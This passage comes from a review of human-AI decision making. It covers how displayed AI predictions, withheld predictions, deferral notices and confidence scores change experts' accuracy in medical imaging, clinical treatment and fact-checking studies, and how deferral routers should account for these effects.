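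Accuracy over all 1,034 pairs rose from 69% to 74%, mainly because the AI's advice could correct over three times as many answers as it could spoil. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, so a policy that routed these cases as a group would have kept them with the AI. The endoscopists left 154 wrong answers unchanged despite correct advice, a sign that they under-responded to it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured switching more directly, by recording people's first answers before showing them the AI's suggestions. Across 3,544 disagreements, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The table compares these results with the estimates from the camera-trap experiment and the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. In the last column, b is the share of cases where only the person is right, and c is the share where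 only the AI is right.

| Source of the rates | Helpful rate, α | Harmful rate, β | Advice raises accuracy if b/c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues (estimated) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Roser and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | 0.48 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Berger and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.7 |

The standard rule defers cases where b/c is at least 1. At the endoscopists' rates, displaying the prediction would help on deferred cases where the expert's advantage is small (b/c below about 1.3) and do harm where b/c is higher. This assumes the rates stay the same on deferred cases, which none of the last three sources tested.

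### Anchoring among pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a task with a numerical answer, so experts could move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on display. They did half of each round under a 10-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

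The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, the expert moved their estimate across 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 moved the estimate to the correct side of the threshold and 38 moved it to the wrong side.

Displayed advice can therefore bring estimates closer to the truth on average even while changing more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A router should use the measure of accuracy that matters for the decision. The paper does not report how many answers the AI could have corrected or spoiled, so the counts cannot be converted into switching rates.

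To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's and 0.30 when it was further away, so bad advice still affected the experts' answers.

The study had no group that repeated the task without AI. People's estimates vary from one reading to the next, so some of the 67 changes might have happened anyway. This variation could also exaggerate the difference between 0.74 and 0.30, because a second unaided estimate would tend to land nearer the AI's when the AI was closer to the truth.

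### Confidence

In the camera-trap experiment, displaying the prediction increased agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points when participants had low confidence in their answers and 4.5 points when they had high confidence. Roser and colleagues found a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 9, the endoscopists' unaided confidence averaged 2.80 on the answers they changed from right to wrong and 3.44 on those they changed from wrong to right.

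Policies tend to defer cases on which the model has low confidence. If experts are also less sure of those cases, switching rates measured on ordinary cases will be too low for the deferred ones. Bondi and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.27 between people's ratings and the model's scores, which suggests some overlap between the cases that are difficult for people and those that are difficult for the model.

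An expert's confidence means something different after they see the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (the expert ignored the AI) to 1 (the expert adopted its estimate). Each extra point of unaided confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.03 less reliance, while each extra point of confidence when using the AI was associated with 0.08 more. People who have moved towards the AI's answer may feel more certain because they agree with it. A router that uses an expert's confidence should therefore use a rating given before the advice appears.

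### Experience

Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced staff relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, which ran from under 5 years in the field to over 15. Only two participants were on the lowest step.

Radiology experiments show larger differences. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined how nine readers responded when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark displayed. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

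Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions that the AI was simulated and these figures may not carry over to practice.

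Experienced people may also resist correct advice. Among the endoscopists, the four experts corrected 28% of the answers that the AI could have fixed, while the 18 non-experts corrected 38%. Both groups gave up correct answers after wrong advice at about the same rate, 28% for experts and 29% for non-experts. At these rates, the standard rule would still route the experts' cases correctly but would defer slightly too few to the non-experts. The expert figure for wrong advice rests on only 18 answers, so the comparison is tentative.

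Professionals may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, than results from the public suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested domain experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the others. Many of the rest used online workers who had little reason to check the AI carefully.

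Training may make people less likely to switch to wrong AI advice without making them more willing to accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on an aircraft identification task. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the predicted rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often. The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference.

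How the system was described also affected cadets. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, so the same description can affect one group of users and not another.

### Time pressure and repeated use

In the pathology study, experts abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 aided assessments under each condition. But their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown on each image may not reproduce.

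Time pressure can weaken the effect of advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier pathology experiment in which the AI's advice sometimes matched a pathologist's wrong estimate. The match reinforced the error, but less so under time pressure. The two switching rates do not capture this reinforcement, because the expert and the AI already agree.

Switching rates can also change as people use a system. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One version of the adviser gave advice on every decision, and the other withheld it on a random subset. All the advice was sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

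People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less advice over repeated decisions, but withholding some of the advice reduced this decline. They accepted more advice when some was withheld, while people who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Switching rates that a developer measures while the system displays every prediction may therefore change once it displays only some of them.

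## Why hiding the prediction does not bring back the unaided expert

If displayed predictions change experts' answers, the obvious remedy is to hide the predictions on deferred cases. The expert would then decide alone, and unaided accuracy would be the right measure for fitting the router. Retrospective simulations of deferral usually assume this.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used emergency department records to simulate a second model that hid the predictions most likely to be wrong or uncertain. On discharge decisions at one hospital, clinicians alone scored 0.905 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated clinicians scored 0.814 when they saw every prediction, and with the best version of hiding, they scored 0.914. The 0.009 gain over clinicians alone depends on clinicians deciding the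 cases with hidden predictions exactly as they had without any AI. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users would interpret a missing alert.

### A test with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by asking clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of them, so every case required three separate treatment decisions. The 45 cases were based on real hospital patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct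 diagnoses.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI tool's predictions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers had picked 28 of the 135 predictions for the 45 patients to withhold, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong. Before starting, these 134 clinicians had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against a condition and that they should make their own assessment.

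The table gives the results for those 28 predictions. A false negative is a failure to give a treatment the patient needed, and a false positive is a treatment the patient did not need. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from clinicians working alone.

| | Alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
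| False-positive rate | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

Showing the predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, which implies a net harmful switching rate of roughly 0.2, close to the rates in the camera-trap experiment and the ten pooled datasets. Withholding the predictions prevented the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives.

The difference between 62% and 55% was not significant, but accuracy may still have fallen. A fall of 7 points would matter to a router. In the chest X-ray study by Farzaneh and colleagues, it would remove about two thirds of the physicians' 10.2-point advantage on the deferred X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition only with clinicians working alone, so they did not test whether 55% was better than 50%.

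The figures in the table come from three separate statistical models, so they do not combine exactly. For example, clinicians who were right on 58% of the needed treatments and 59% of the unneeded ones could not have an overall accuracy of 55%. A developer who wants to use such rates in a routing rule would need the raw counts.

### When accuracy recovers but the errors change

The clinicians also rated how likely each condition was, and the researchers counted a rating of 50 or more out of 100 as a diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy, the main preregistered outcome, was 63% for clinicians alone, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them hidden. On this measure, hiding the predictions almost restored unaided performance.

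But the errors behind the two similar averages were different. With the predictions withheld, the false-negative rate was 46%, compared with 39% for clinicians alone, and the false-positive rate was 21%, compared with 28%. Clinicians made fewer correct and incorrect diagnoses, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the averages. Neither change was significant, so both may be due to chance. False negatives did rise significantly for treatment, but that was not the main registered outcome, and the result needs replication.

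An older breast screening trial had a similar pattern. It found no significant effect on readers' average sensitivity or specificity from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reanalysed the trial's data and found that readers changed about 28% of their decisions between the readings with and without CAD. Some of this is the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same image twice. But readers who were unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move towards the correct decision with it, and the reanalysis found no such tendency for cancers.

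### How a missing prediction can act as advice

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra false negatives. Clinicians may have taken the deferral notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. This would be an example of availability bias, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily.

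The second explanation applies only when a system shows some predictions about a case and hides others. In the camera-trap experiment, each image had only one prediction, and replacing it with a notice raised accuracy. A router that defers whole cases would avoid the competition between visible and hidden conditions, but experts could still misread the notice.

Both explanations imply that clinicians became less willing to act on the deferred condition, which should have reduced false positives as well. The false-positive rate did fall for diagnosis, but for treatment it stayed at its unaided level.

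The CAD research provides stronger evidence that people treat the absence of a mark as a negative finding. Alberdi and colleagues had 20 readers assess 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the tool's output, and another 19 readers assess the same cases without it. The tool had left nine of the cancers completely unmarked. Readers with the tool recalled these patients for further tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Excluding the six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram changed the figures to 33% and 54%. On unmarked normal cases, readers with the tool raised fewer false alarms and were right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers without it.

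The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. But the group with the tool included more radiologists, the most qualified readers (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19). A lack of qualifications is therefore unlikely to explain that group's results.

These readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All 20 had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. The new set had 9 unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases, and the researchers had not told the readers that the mix had changed.

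Even with the prediction hidden, a deferral notice can be evidence of disease. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a well-calibrated model defers those it rates between 30% and 70% likely to have it. A notice then raises the probability of disease from 10% to at least 30%. An expert who is used to detection tools and takes the notice as reassurance will lower their estimate when they should raise it.

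Alberdi and colleagues describe two ways in which a tool's failure to mark a cancer could lead readers to miss it. Readers may search an unmarked image less carefully and never see the abnormality, or they may see it and decide it is harmless because the tool did not mark it. Eye tracking offers some evidence on the first. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced breast screening readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, but the rate at which their gaze settled on points in the image fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Such a small change in gaze seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, so the readers may also have dismissed abnormalities they had seen.

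In the same study, specificity rose from 21% to 39% on normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, so the readers became less inclined to recall patients even where the AI had raised suspicion. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal case on which the AI displayed scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area without AI, but only two did so when they could see the scores. Because every reader worked without AI first, the change could also come from reading the cases a second time.

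### Whether instructions can prevent it

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that a first message about the tool's fallibility had no effect on overreliance. A stronger message reduced it, and a third experiment with fewer targets to find had a similar result. Explanations can therefore help, but a developer cannot assume that a given wording works. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to answer a question about the notice correctly before continuing, but their false-negative rate for treatment was still higher than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might do more.

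Telling people that an AI has passed work to them does not always hurt their performance. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 196 participants in which an AI delegated some cases to a person. Delegation improved participants' performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. The researchers attribute these improvements to participants' greater confidence in their own ability to do the task.

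In the clinical study, clinicians found the cases slightly more difficult when they saw the notice. On a four-point scale, average difficulty was 1.17 for clinicians alone, 1.20 with the predictions shown and 1.27 with them withheld. A sense of difficulty may have helped the camera-trap volunteers concentrate, but the clinicians' accuracy did not improve.

### What the design can support

The comparison between withheld predictions and no AI is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians may have tired or changed their approach as the survey went on. False negatives rose in both AI groups, to 41% and 42%, as they would have if clinicians had become more reluctant to treat.

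Results for the predictions that stayed on display count somewhat against this explanation. A general reluctance to treat should have raised the false-negative rate for those conditions too, but the rate was 15% without AI, 13% in the group that saw everything and 11% in the group that received notices. However, the displayed predictions were right 91% of the time, which could have hidden the effect. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have settled the question.

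Random assignment does support a comparison between the two AI groups. Their false-negative rates were almost the same, but the false-positive rate was 14 points lower in the group with withheld predictions. Hiding wrong predictions appears to have prevented unnecessary treatments but not missed ones.

Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, but no working system has these. This let them study the effect of the notice separately from the quality of the deferral policy. It also meant the model was right on only about a tenth of the deferred predictions, so deferring was the better choice even when the expert was only 55% accurate. A real policy defers cases on which the model is right much more often (57.7% in the camera-trap data), so a drop of a few points in the expert's accuracy could make deferring the worse choice.

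The cases were written vignettes in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. Clinicians with a real patient may feel more pressure to get the answer right, and they would have more time to learn what a deferral means.

Experience with decision support tools may limit the rise in false negatives. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such a tool in their practice, the false-negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% with the notice. Among the 78 who had, it rose from 35% to 37%, and their accuracy returned to its unaided level of 61%. Jabbour and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance. The clinicians who had used a tool were older, more likely to be men, and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Professional role alone probably does not explain the difference, since the false-negative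 rate rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among the others. The survey asked about decision support tools in general, which include software without AI, so it is unclear what kind of experience would help.

### Effects on the advice that remains visible

Withholding some predictions can also change how people use the rest. On the conditions whose predictions were still displayed, clinicians in the notice group were right 83% of the time, compared with 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 76% without AI. Weighting by the number of predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with selective withholding. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would prefer selective withholding and could overlook the missed treatments among the deferred conditions.

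The personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues was designed to measure this effect on later advice. One version of the adviser withheld advice on two of eight decisions, displaying "No advice available" instead. The researchers had told its users that it would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

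Among the 115 participants who rated their financial expertise highest, those whose AI had withheld some advice accepted 53.3% of the final recommendations, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI had always advised. The other 340 participants accepted 68.1% with withholding and 73.4% without. That drop could be due to chance, but the effect of withholding differed significantly between the two groups. Participants' accuracy on their first answers did not predict how they responded to withholding, so sorting experts by past accuracy might not identify those who become more receptive to advice.

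Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to reduced mental effort. With some advice withheld, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 when the AI always advised, while the others reported no change. But in the statistical analysis, the reduced burden accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Something else must explain most of the effect, and the researchers found no support for several other explanations, including greater confidence in the AI.

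Because the adviser was never wrong, the experiment could not measure the harmful switching rate. With an AI that makes mistakes, people who become more receptive could adopt more wrong predictions as well as more correct ones. Brown and colleagues point out that users who learn that a system hides its bad predictions may trust the visible ones too much. Aided accuracy on the displayed cases can therefore depend on how often the policy withholds advice on the others. A developer who changes the deferral thresholds may need to remeasure aided accuracy.

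### Routing when errors have unequal costs

Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily. A router that compares only accuracies gives both errors the same weight. To weight them differently, let p be the probability that a patient with features x needs treatment, C_FN the cost of a missed treatment and C_FP the cost of an unnecessary one. If FNR and FPR are the expert's false-negative and false-positive rates on such patients and f is the fee for consulting the expert, in the same units, the router should defer when

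C_FN · p · FNR + C_FP · (1 − p) · FPR + f < cost of the model's answer.

The model's answer costs C_FN · p if it recommends no treatment and C_FP · (1 − p) if it recommends treatment.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with the same features need treatment. A missed treatment counts as a loss of 3, an unnecessary treatment as a loss of 1, and consulting the expert adds no loss. The model should recommend treatment for all 100, because the total loss would be 60, compared with 120 for treating nobody. Suppose the notice raises the expert's false-negative rate from 30% to 40% and lowers the false-positive rate from 30% to about 23%.

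| Who decides | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unaided | 12 | 18 | 70 | 54 |
| Expert, with notice | 16 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Model | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The expert is right on 70 patients with or without the notice. A router that uses the unaided error rates would calculate a loss of 54 and defer. The actual loss would be 62, so the model should decide. Measuring the expert's overall accuracy with the notice displayed would not reveal the mistake, because that accuracy is the same without the notice.

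The two error rates therefore have to come from experts who saw the same notice and the same other predictions that they will see in use. Removing the notice as well would not guarantee unaided behaviour, because readers in the CAD studies responded to the absence of marks even without a message, and experts may form beliefs about which cases reach them. An archive of unaided decisions with reliable labels can supply p and the expected loss from the model's answer, but not the expert's error rates under the notice.

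## Measuring expert accuracy with the AI's score on display

A developer who plans to display the AI's score can measure expert accuracy with the score on display instead of inferring it from records of unaided work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) built a method on this idea in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and tested it with 3,501 people who checked facts with an AI's help. For some groups of cases, estimates based on unaided records differed from the accuracy of people who saw the AI's score by as much as 12 percentage points, but this error hardly changed which cases the system should defer.

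### Accuracy at each score

The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. For each case, the AI displays a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and x stands for this score rather than for the features of the case. V(x) is the share of cases people get right when they see the score x, which is the aided accuracy H1 measured separately at each score.

Because x is calibrated, it also gives the model's accuracy. If x is above one half, the AI answers yes and is right with probability x. Otherwise it answers no and is right with probability 1 − x. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of the two, and the system should automate a case when

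max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

If consulting the expert costs a fee f, V(x) − f replaces V(x). This is the corrected deferral rule for a router whose only input is the score, as in the two-threshold method.

A perfectly rational expert's accuracy would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI's answer. With no fee, automation improves accuracy only where experts use the score poorly.

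The shape of V also determines what the system should display. Suppose half of a group of statements score 0.24 and half score 0.81. In the experiment, people's estimated accuracy was 73% at the first score and 79% at the second, which averages 76%. If people saw only the group's average score, about 0.53, they would be right about 63% of the time. When V is convex (curved upward like a bowl), replacing individual scores with their average cannot raise accuracy, so the system should display the exact score on every case it defers. V might not be convex if confident scores made people much less careful, and hiding some scores could then help.

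### When the displayed probability is enough

V comes from people who see every score, but a developer can use it to predict accuracy under other displays. This requires assuming that accuracy depends only on the probability the display conveys, not on its wording or on the spread of scores behind an average. For example, people must be as accurate when they learn that the score is 0.7 as when they learn that it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

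Agarwal and colleagues show that the assumption holds for rational experts whose own evidence is independent of the AI's, given the true answer. It can also hold for people who give the AI too little weight, or who put in less effort when the AI is confident, as long as these responses depend only on the displayed probability. The developer only needs to know how often people make mistakes at each score and does not need to know why they make them.

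The assumption usually fails when the expert and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, the expert knows exactly what the AI knows, and the expert's accuracy can be either 50% or 100% when the displayed score is 0.5. It is 50% if the AI's own score is 0.5, because the expert is also guessing. But if the AI is certain of every answer and the system displays only the average score, the expert is also certain and accuracy is 100%.

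The correlation between the fact-checkers' unaided assessments and the AI's scores was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The correlation could be higher when a doctor's assessment and a model's score are based on the same image.

Deferral notices are also hard to fit into this framework because their wording can affect people's answers, as it may have in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The fact-checking experiment displayed only probabilities, so its results do not cover such notices.

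### Stage 1: fact-checking with every score displayed

Participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, the platform used in the camera-trap experiment. They judged statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. Each screen showed a statement, the AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own probability. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. After each statement they learned the correct answer, feedback that experts often don't get at work.

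The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calculated its raw score from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", then calibrated that score against the database's labels.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, for a total of 45,030 fact-checks. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's score was 0.5, meaning it could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI alone.

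Without a fee, the system should therefore defer statements with scores between 0.33 and 0.69. A fee narrows this range. At a score of 0.5, consulting a person is worthwhile if the fee is equivalent to less than 12 points of accuracy. At 0.57, where people were right about 64% of the time, the limit is about 7 points. A statistical test showed no evidence against convexity, so under this method the system should display the exact score on every deferred statement.

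### Why people did worse than the AI they could see

People who would have done better by copying the AI are under-responding to it. They may underrate the AI's information or overrate their own. Participants were clearly overconfident, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's score with their own evidence, using data from the second stage, in which people judged some statements without seeing individual scores. Correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Perfectly rational use of both sources would have raised it by 2.2. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, which assumes that all participants combined the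 evidence in the same way.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on statements scored 0.5. Some of that difference may be because confidently scored statements are easier to check, so the comparison with people who saw no individual scores is more informative. Displaying scores cut the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. The reduction was 7.0 seconds for scores above 0.75 and 1.0 second for scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

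Displaying the score reduced people's effort but had little overall effect on the quality of their own evidence. The researchers estimate that if people had relied on that evidence alone, the lost effort would have lowered their accuracy by 0.1 points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points for scores below 0.25. The deferred statements had mid-range scores, where displaying the score barely reduced effort.

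Effort may matter more in work other than fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment on recruiters, in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and a less precise one led to better decisions overall. A curve measured on paid fact-checkers may therefore poorly predict recruiters' behavior.

### Stage 2: predictions for five policies

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then used the curve from the first stage to predict the accuracy of five policies. They registered the second-stage policies in August 2024 in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an amendment to their research plan. In the second stage that September, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

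Asterisks mark results that differed significantly from the prediction.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide those from 0.33 to 0.69 with the score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide those from 0.40 to 0.67 without the score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with the score | 73.5% | 72.3%* |
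| People decide everything with one of three average scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9%* |

The method ranked automation with scores first and people without scores last, which matched the observed results. Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with having people decide every case with the score. People also contributed to accuracy, since the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

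The close match in the first two rows is less impressive than it looks, because only the human share of the accuracy could differ from the prediction. The AI decides more than half of the statements under these policies, and the researchers calculated its share from the calibrated scores instead of observing it.

The first miss, for people who decided everything with the score, does not count against the assumption, because the display was the same as in the first stage. The miss may have occurred because participants differed between stages, or because seeing several kinds of display changed how they worked. Still, it shows that a measured curve can be off by about a point when the same task is repeated with new people.

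The second miss does count against the method. People who weren't shown individual scores did 1.6 points better than the first-stage curve predicted, and 2.0 points better than a curve estimated from the second stage, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. The method therefore overstated the benefit of displaying scores when people make every decision, predicting a gain of 6.2 points when the observed gain was about 3.5.

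Predicting unaided accuracy from aided data introduces its own errors. If the deferral system will hide its predictions from experts, unaided data may be the better starting point.

### How unaided data performed in the same test

The policy with three average scores allows a direct test of unaided data. It grouped statements into those scoring below 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.68, and above 0.68. People saw the group's average score (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) instead of the statement's exact score.

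A developer with only unaided records would estimate accuracy in each band from people who had judged such statements without seeing the scores. Agarwal and colleagues did this with their second-stage data and estimated accuracies of 0.61, 0.64 and 0.74. The first and third estimates were significantly too low.

| Score band | Estimate from unaided data | Prediction from V | Observed with advice | AI alone |
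|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 | about 0.76 |
| Above 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | about 0.81 |

The unaided data underestimated accuracy by 12 points in the lower band and 4 points in the upper band. The method based on V was within a point in both.

Both errors were large, but neither would have changed the routing. Because the AI is calibrated, an average score of 0.24 means that it is right about 76% of the time when it answers "false", and an average of 0.81 means that it is right about 81% of the time when it answers "true". People are less accurate than this with or without advice, so a policy using either estimate would leave these statements with the AI. In the middle band, unaided data and V both predicted that people would be 64% accurate, which is better than the AI could do, so a policy using either estimate would defer to people.

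The bands are broad, so they could conceal routing errors on individual scores. The best policy that displays scores defers statements from 0.33 upwards, while the best policy that hides them starts at 0.40. If a developer designed a router for people without scores and then displayed the scores, the AI would keep some statements in between that people would answer better. The loss would be small, because people and the AI are equally accurate at 0.33 and the convex shape of V limits people's advantage at 0.39 to about 4 points.

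The estimation errors would matter more if the organisation could not automate, or if it needed to forecast how well its staff would perform. A forecast based on unaided accuracy underestimates reviewers who see the scores, predicting 68.9% correct answers instead of 72.3%. The camera-trap result was the opposite, because displaying predictions there lowered accuracy.

### Little benefit from showing uncertain scores

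In the experiment, deferring uncertain cases was almost as accurate with their scores hidden (74.7%) as with them displayed (74.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The shape of V explains why. In the range where the system defers, people's accuracy varied only from about 62% to 69%, so there was little to gain from knowing whether a score was 0.45 or 0.60. Confident scores affected accuracy much more, but the AI decided those cases itself. A policy that defers on uncertain scores therefore removes most of the cases in which the score would have changed the expert's accuracy.

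This helps explain why unaided data can be good enough. The policy that hid scores deferred almost exactly the cases in the middle band, where the unaided estimate and the prediction from V were both 64%. A developer who used unaided accuracy would have forecast this policy's performance correctly.

However, the participants had some help, because they saw the same average score of 0.57 for every deferred statement and so knew roughly what share of the statements were true. An expert who receives deferred cases with no information about them might do worse.

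The display may also explain why the result differs from that of the camera-trap experiment, where people saw a definite answer instead of a probability. A score of 0.55 gives people less reason to abandon their own answer than a definite answer does. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

The policy that hid the scores also took less human time, mainly because it deferred fewer statements. When people decided every statement with the score displayed, they spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, the time fell to 20.0 seconds for the policy that displayed scores and 16.0 seconds for the one that hid them. Displaying scores gained at most 0.2 points, which may not justify the extra 4 seconds per statement.

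More elaborate designs offered little improvement. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the AI's score with each person's stated probability, and it reached 75.3% accuracy. They also estimated separate curves for participants grouped by accuracy, carefulness, overconfidence or understanding of the instructions. Tailoring the policies to these groups raised predicted accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

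### How automation changes beliefs about the remaining cases

A deferral policy can change experts' accuracy even when they see no AI advice, because it changes the mix of cases they receive. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a system that can only approve statements as true. It approves those with scores above 0.58 and sends the rest to people without showing them the scores.

Fixed unaided data predict that people will be right on 61.2% of the remaining statements, while the method based on V predicts 65.3%. The difference comes from people's beliefs about how many statements are true. In the full set, 65.4% are true, so an unsure person has good reason to lean towards "true". The automated approvals remove most of the true statements, so the same leaning causes errors, but people can adjust if they know that the mix has changed.

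Both figures are predictions, and the researchers did not test this policy. The higher one assumes that people know what share of the statements they receive are true. The lower one may be more accurate if the organisation changes its automation threshold without telling anyone, which would leave people in the same position as the mammogram readers Alberdi and colleagues studied.

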